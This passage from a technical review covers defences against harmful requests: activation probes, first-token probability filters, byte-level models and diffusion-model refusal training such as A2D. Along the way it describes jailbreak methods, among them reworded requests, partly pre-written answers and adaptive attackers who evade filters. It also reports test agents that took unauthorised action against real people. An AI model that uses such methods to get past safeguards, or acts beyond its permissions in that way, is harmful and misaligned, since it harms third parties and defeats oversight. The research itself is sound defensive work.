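A separate classifier may split a request into different tokens than the protected model does, or be worse at processing the request's language or cipher. The probe uses activations that the model computed from its own tokens. If the model has translated or decoded a request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain some of the request's meaning. A probe may therefore benefit when the model learns to read new kinds of text, and the limits on filters weaker than the model don't apply to it in the same way.

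Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. They set each filter to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the larger one, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than either alone.

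These results don't show which advantage matters most. The probe used a larger model than either classifier, so its success may come more from that model's abilities than from the shared tokens. It also flagged more harmless science questions. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the combinations using the test data, which makes the comparison slightly too favourable to the combinations.

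A probe has little to detect if the model's activations don't reflect the harm in a request. Even if they do, the probe's weights *w* are learned from a limited set of examples and may not fit the activations for a language or notation missing from that set. Translated training data should help, but only with languages that the model and the translator handle well.

Attackers may also learn to influence the activations. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than influencing the model's answer. The 7,000 exchanges can't test that claim fully, because nobody designed them to defeat this probe. Red-teaming is a better test, but the participants couldn't see the activations.

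### Detecting harm from the first token's probabilities

The model's output probabilities also contain information about whether a request is harmful. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) used the probabilities of an answer's first token to detect harmful requests before the model writes anything.

An obvious approach is to look at the probabilities of tokens that begin refusals, such as "Sorry". How well this works depends heavily on the model:

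| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Accuracy, refusal tokens | Accuracy with other tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 7.0% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 38.9% | 76.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 93.9% | 45.8% | 71.2% | 97.5% |

The second and third columns show results for refusal tokens alone. The two Qwen models use the same 22 refusal tokens, so the tokeniser can't explain the gap between them, which seems to come from training. Qwen3-8B has a more consistent style of refusal. The same token was the most likely of the 22 for 98.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 61.3 per cent for Qwen2-7B.

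To find more useful tokens, Lee and colleagues compared each token's average probability after harmful requests, μ<sub>h</sub>, with its average after harmless ones, μ<sub>b</sub>:

$$\Delta(v) = |\mu_h(v) - \mu_b(v)|$$

The filter uses the 500 tokens with the largest differences in Llama 3 8B, matched to the tokens of other models. It compares the probabilities of these tokens for a new request with their probabilities for known harmful requests. It blocks the new request if the average distance to the five closest known harmful requests is small enough.

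Most of these tokens are unrelated to refusal, and the method doesn't seem to depend on visible refusals. When Lee and colleagues chose tokens using only the 19 harmful requests, out of the original 253, that Llama had answered, they got 88 per cent of the same tokens and almost the same accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

The method depends on training after pretraining. Its accuracy was 68.4 per cent on the base model Gemma 7B and 94.0 per cent on the instruction-tuned version. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, although instruction tuning also changes how a model begins ordinary answers. Accuracy fell from 96.6 per cent with the first token to 84.5 per cent with the third, as one would expect if refusals are determined early in the response.

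False alarms remain a problem for some models. The filter flagged 3.9 per cent of harmless health questions with Llama 3 8B but 13.7 per cent with Qwen2-7B.

Lee and colleagues also tested their filter against an attacker who knows how it works and can compute how each change to a prompt affects it. The filter's detection rate on 50 prompts fell from 100 to 48 per cent under this attack. Under a similar attack, the WildGuard classifier's rate fell from 99.7 to 22 per cent, and the rates of three others fell to 2 per cent or less. Lee and colleagues suggest that their filter held up better because an attacker has to mislead it while also getting the same model to give a harmful answer. The same reasoning applies to activation probes, so the result gives some support to Anthropic's claim. However, a filter based on the model's own computation can still fail about half the time against an attacker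 with full access.

### Tests by outside groups

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of their system. However, the results above are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic also chose the questions and graded the answers.

Outside testers have found that safeguards are getting stronger but can still be broken. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. For some models, the time needed to do this rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in its resistance to attack, so Davies attributes the progress to work on safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that attacks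 on the best-protected models now take longer and need more skill, at least for some kinds of request.

In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its results, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal bypasses for the best-defended systems. Hours of human red-teaming are therefore an incomplete measure of how well a safeguard will resist attacks.

Some government testers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute described 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The misuse classifiers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were disabled in the runs where it took such action, so those runs don't show whether the classifiers would have prevented it.

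Lack of access to new models can also limit outside testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute therefore could not look for weaknesses in that model's safeguards before users could.

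## Models without subword tokens or left-to-right generation

The defences described so far leave the tokeniser and the order of generation unchanged. Changing one of them tests whether it causes a particular weakness. A model that reads raw bytes shouldn't have weaknesses caused by the tokeniser, and a model that writes in another order shouldn't have those caused by writing from left to right. Both kinds of model exist, but they often also differ from ordinary models in size and training data, which makes the cause harder to isolate in many comparisons.

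### Grouping bytes into patches

A byte-level model has a vocabulary of 256 units, one for each value a byte can take. A string has only one byte sequence, so non-canonical tokenisations can't arise. However, the sequences are longer, because a text has on average at least four times as many bytes as tokens. Recent models therefore combine three networks. A small one reads the bytes and groups them into patches, a large one runs once per patch, and another small one turns the results back into bytes.

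The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, developed at Meta, places the boundaries where the text is hard to predict. A separate language model with 100 million parameters estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of every possible next byte *v*. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

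If four bytes are equally likely, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one byte has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, H is about 0.06. A new patch starts wherever H exceeds a threshold or, in another version, wherever it rises sharply. In the name "George R.R. Martin", the G and the first e are hard to predict and the rest is easy, so the name is split into two patches, *G* and *eorge R.R. Martin*.

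H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, needs no separate model because it learns its boundaries along with everything else. It compares the activations at each byte with those at the byte before:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *q<sub>t</sub>* and *k*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are learned transformations of the two sets of activations, and cos is their cosine similarity. A patch starts where *p<sub>t</sub>* is at least 0.5. This yes-or-no decision is hard to train because a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change it. H-Net therefore blends the large network's result for each new patch with its results for earlier patches, using more of the earlier results when the boundary is less certain. At *p<sub>t</sub>* = 0.5, the new result makes up half of the blend. The blend changes smoothly with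 *p<sub>t</sub>*, so training can adjust the weights that determine *p<sub>t</sub>*.

The network could still make every byte a patch or merge almost everything. An extra loss term discourages both:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = N\,F\,G + \frac{N\,(1-F)\,(1-G)}{N-1}$$

*F* is the share of bytes that start a patch, *G* the average of *p<sub>t</sub>* and *N* the target length. With *N* = 6, the term is 6 if every byte starts a patch, 1.2 if almost none does, and 1 if one in six does. In practice, the smaller H-Net's patches averaged 4.8 bytes, close to GPT-2's average of 4.6 bytes per token.

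Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted Olmo 3 instead of training a model from scratch. They first froze its large network and trained small networks around it to imitate the original model, including where its tokeniser cuts text. The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt, because a tokeniser's cuts also depend on what follows. Whether it cuts after *flower*, for example, depends on whether *bed* or *s* comes next. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a typical pretraining run.

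Bolmo still depends partly on its old tokeniser. Its patches approximate the old tokens, and it adds the embedding of a matching subword token to each byte. But it has direct access to every letter and shares most of its training history with Olmo 3, so the two make an unusually close comparison.

### Equal computation and equal size

Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and an ordinary model with Llama 3's tokeniser, using the same data and amount of computation. BLT averaged 61.1 per cent on seven tasks and the ordinary model 60.0. However, they lowered BLT's threshold when testing it, which improved its scores but made the large network run more often. A version that cut text at spaces, into patches of about 6 bytes, needed less computation to run and averaged 58.0. Hwang and colleagues also matched data and computation, and report that H-Net did at least as well as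 ordinary models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Models that use the same amount of computation can differ in size. BLT stores large tables of embeddings for groups of three to eight bytes, which take little computation to look up but use memory. When Minixhofer and colleagues counted these tables, the BLT model labelled as having 7 billion parameters had 10.55 billion, and the 1-billion version had 4.53 billion. Bolmo 7B has 7.63 billion, only 4.5 per cent more than Olmo 3. It scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 on most general tasks and clearly lower in maths (48.9 against 55.3), though Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the continued training rather than the change to bytes.

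Byte-level models have an advantage when developers want to process text in longer units. An ordinary model needs a larger vocabulary to use longer tokens, and its last step computes a probability for every vocabulary entry. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this extra computation outweighed the computation saved by longer tokens once the vocabulary reached somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. A byte-level model can lengthen its patches without this extra computation, though its quality gradually declines.

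### Does reading bytes fix spelling?

On CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters, BLT scored 54.1 per cent, while the matched model with Llama 3's tokeniser scored 27.5 per cent. On the task of spelling out a word, BLT scored 99.9 per cent and the matched model 1.1 per cent.

The tokeniser can't fully explain that last gap, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled out single-token words almost perfectly despite having tokenisers. Some of the ordinary model's failures may be due to the form of its answers. When asked whether a word contained a given letter, it scored 0 per cent, although guessing yes or no would score about 50. BLT scored 55.9, hardly better than guessing.

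Minixhofer and colleagues compared more models on the same benchmark:

| Model | Reads | CUTE score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Subword tokens | 27.5% |
| H-Net, two versions | Bytes | 17.4% and 24.2% |
| BLT 1B | Bytes | 37.6% |
| Bolmo 1B | Bytes | 60.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Subword tokens | 56.9% |
| BLT 7B | Bytes | 52.3% |
| Bolmo 7B | Bytes | 78.6% |

H-Net and the larger BLT read every letter but scored lower than ordinary models of similar nominal size. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 compensated for its tokeniser by training on much more text. Training on 75 million tokens of exercises similar to the CUTE tasks also helped Bolmo. But when they gave Olmo 3 the same continued training, including the exercises, Bolmo still did better. This is the best evidence here that the tokeniser itself makes spelling harder to learn. It also fits their conclusion that models learn about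 characters mainly through scale, and that byte-level models learn about them sooner.

Noisy text gives a similar result. Pagnoni and colleagues added five kinds of noise to HellaSwag, including dropped letters, repeated letters and random capitals. The matched ordinary model's average score fell from 79.1 to 56.9 per cent, and BLT's from 80.6 to 64.3. Llama 3.1, which also has a tokeniser but was trained on 16 times as much text, fell from 80.7 to 64.3. Reading bytes therefore helped about as much as the extra training, though BLT still lost 16 points.

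### The missing safety test

No one appears to have published a test of how reliably byte-level models refuse harmful requests. BLT, H-Net and Bolmo are essentially base models, so they would need refusal training before such a test.

Bolmo and Olmo 3 would be a good pair to compare. They would need the same continued training, the same refusal examples and the same test requests in plain and altered forms. The tests would also need harmless requests altered in the same ways, to measure over-refusal. Transferring weight changes from Olmo 3 to Bolmo might shorten the training. Minixhofer and colleagues took the changes that instruction training had made to Olmo 3's weights and added them to Bolmo's. Bolmo's score for following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent, about the same as that of the trained Olmo 3. This kind of transfer doesn't work for every model, and whether refusals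 would carry over is unknown.

The test would also have to distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) did this for 10,500 responses from five open models to harmful requests with altered spelling or characters. Some alterations left the requests readable, and their effect on harmful answers varied by model. Others reduced harmful answers almost to zero but also sharply increased comprehension failures.

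A byte-level model could therefore look less safe simply because it reads better. Suppose that an ordinary model understands half of the altered requests and a byte-level model understands 90 per cent, and that each refuses 80 per cent of the ones it understands. The rates of harmful answers are then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 = 18\%$$

although the two models refuse equally well. The fair comparison is the refusal rate among requests that each model understands.

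### Filling in an answer in any order

Diffusion language models change the order of generation and usually keep the tokeniser. In training, a program picks a masking rate λ between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

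Dividing by λ makes up for the different numbers of hidden tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, a λ of 0.25 hides about 25 and a λ of 0.75 hides about 75, and dividing by λ scales both sums up to the equivalent of 100 tokens.

The model starts an answer with every position masked. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, and the program keeps some of these predictions, for example the most confident ones, and leaves the rest masked for the next step. The model can therefore write the end of a sentence before the beginning, but it usually can't change a token once the program has kept it.

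Wyatt and colleagues list this approach among the alternatives to next-token prediction, which they blame for poor planning and for errors that build up over a long answer. Refusals that depend on the first few tokens might seem to be another problem with next-token prediction, since a diffusion model doesn't have to write those tokens first.

### Early steps instead of early words

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A2D* on two instruction-tuned diffusion models, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5. They repeated the comparison that had revealed shallow safety alignment in ordinary models, measuring the KL divergence from the base model over harmful answers to 150 requests. The models filled in the answers from left to right, by confidence or in random order. In all three cases, the divergence was high in the first steps and then fell quickly, so the alignment was still shallow, but it was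 concentrated in the first generation steps instead of the first words.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the two more directly. They found that LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model, most often predicted the words "sorry" and "can't" in the first 8 per cent of steps and near the start of the answer. They then placed a refusal sentence at different points of a 128-token answer before the first step and let base models fill in the rest. These are the rates of harmful answers:

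| Position of the refusal | LLaDA 8B base | Dream 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal supplied | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Start of the answer | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| One eighth of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| A quarter | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters | 41.9% | 60.4% |

A refusal halfway through the answer still made LLaDA much safer. This couldn't happen in a left-to-right model, which would have written the first half before reaching the refusal. But position clearly matters too, since a refusal late in the answer hardly affected Dream.

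Wang and colleagues committed a single refusal word at different steps in the process. The effect was strongest in the earliest steps and mostly gone by step 8 in the base models and by steps 16 to 32 in the instruction-tuned ones. These results may exaggerate how fast the effect fades, because the researchers intervened only if the word was already the model's top prediction somewhere in the answer, which may happen less often in later steps.

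The discarded predictions for unsafe answers often included refusal words. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a word from a list of refusal words was the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some step, but only 4.1 per cent of the answers committed such a word. Refusal words remained among these top predictions for an average of 7.4 steps in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones. Dream showed the same pattern. The 98 per cent probably includes some false positives. Dream's list contains "information" and "really", which also occur in ordinary prose, and the harmless prompts used to weed out such words were programming tasks.

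### Two defences for diffusion models

Wang and colleagues' defence acts on these fading signals without training. If refusal words are probable enough early on, are more probable than words of agreement, and stay that way for three steps, the program fixes a refusal word in the output. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this reduced harmful answers from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent for LLaDA and from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent for Dream. Accuracy on maths and news classification hardly changed, but neither task would show whether the defence makes the models refuse harmless requests. The modest gain for LLaDA suggests that many of its failures have another cause, or that their refusal signals are too weak to trigger the rule.

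A2D, the method from Jeung and colleagues, changes the training data instead. It hides random parts of harmful answers and trains the model to put an end-of-answer marker in every gap. For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original words. The share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all, so the model learns to stop at every stage and position.

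Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to three models that already had safety training, using 30,000 examples. The table gives the rates of harmful answers before and after. The last two rows average two test methods each:

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 14.6% → 2.1% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| Reworded requests | 67.0% → 14.5% | 64.5% → 16.7% | 26.3% → 6.6% |
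| Answer already partly written | 76.3% → 1.6% | 75.2% → 3.7% | 74.2% → 0.0% |

A2D nearly eliminated the failures that depend on how far the model has got in its answer. It also greatly reduced those that depend on the wording of the request, though far more of these remained. Ordinary refusal training on the same source of data left LLaDA with an average failure rate of 51.5 per cent over all five tests, compared with 6.8 per cent for A2D. Both versions could write in any order, so the kind of training example evidently mattered more than the order of generation.

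A2D reduced ability only slightly, with maths scores falling by 0.8 to 2.1 points. It caused no refusals on XSTest, but results were mixed on a harder test of 70 long, harmless prompts that look harmful. LLaDA's rate of helpful answers fell from 55.7 to 47.1 per cent, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7 to 54.3 per cent. Dream answered only about one in seven prompts helpfully, with or without A2D.

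The program can also monitor the probability of the end marker. If it is above 0.9 for the first position at the first step, the program can stop before writing anything. For LLaDA-1.5, this made refusals six times faster and wrongly stopped 1.6 per cent of the XSTest prompts.

These rates don't carry over well to other setups. For nominally the same attack, model and requests, Jeung and colleagues report 82.1 per cent harmful answers from the undefended LLaDA, while Wang and colleagues report 8.6 per cent. The two studies may have used different answer lengths and judges. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

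### What a new design leaves to the data

Some weaknesses come from the tokeniser and disappear when it is removed. A byte-level model can't receive the same string split in two different ways, and a stray space doesn't change how the next word is encoded. The model still has to learn spelling, though this becomes easier.

Changing the order of generation solves less of the problem. A diffusion model can use a refusal that appears later in the text, but it still builds the rest of the answer around whatever it fixes first. Ordinary refusal data also doesn't train diffusion models or left-to-right models to stop partway through an answer. A2D trains diffusion models to do this, as recovery training does for left-to-right models.

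Removing subword tokens or left-to-right generation does not add refusal examples in new wordings or languages. Some reworded requests still get past A2D, as one would expect if safety data covers fewer forms of text than pretraining. A byte-level model would not depend on a tokeniser built mostly from English, but it would probably still comply with many harmful requests in Tajik because it would have few Tajik refusals to learn from. UTF-8 also encodes English more compactly, using one byte for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic one.
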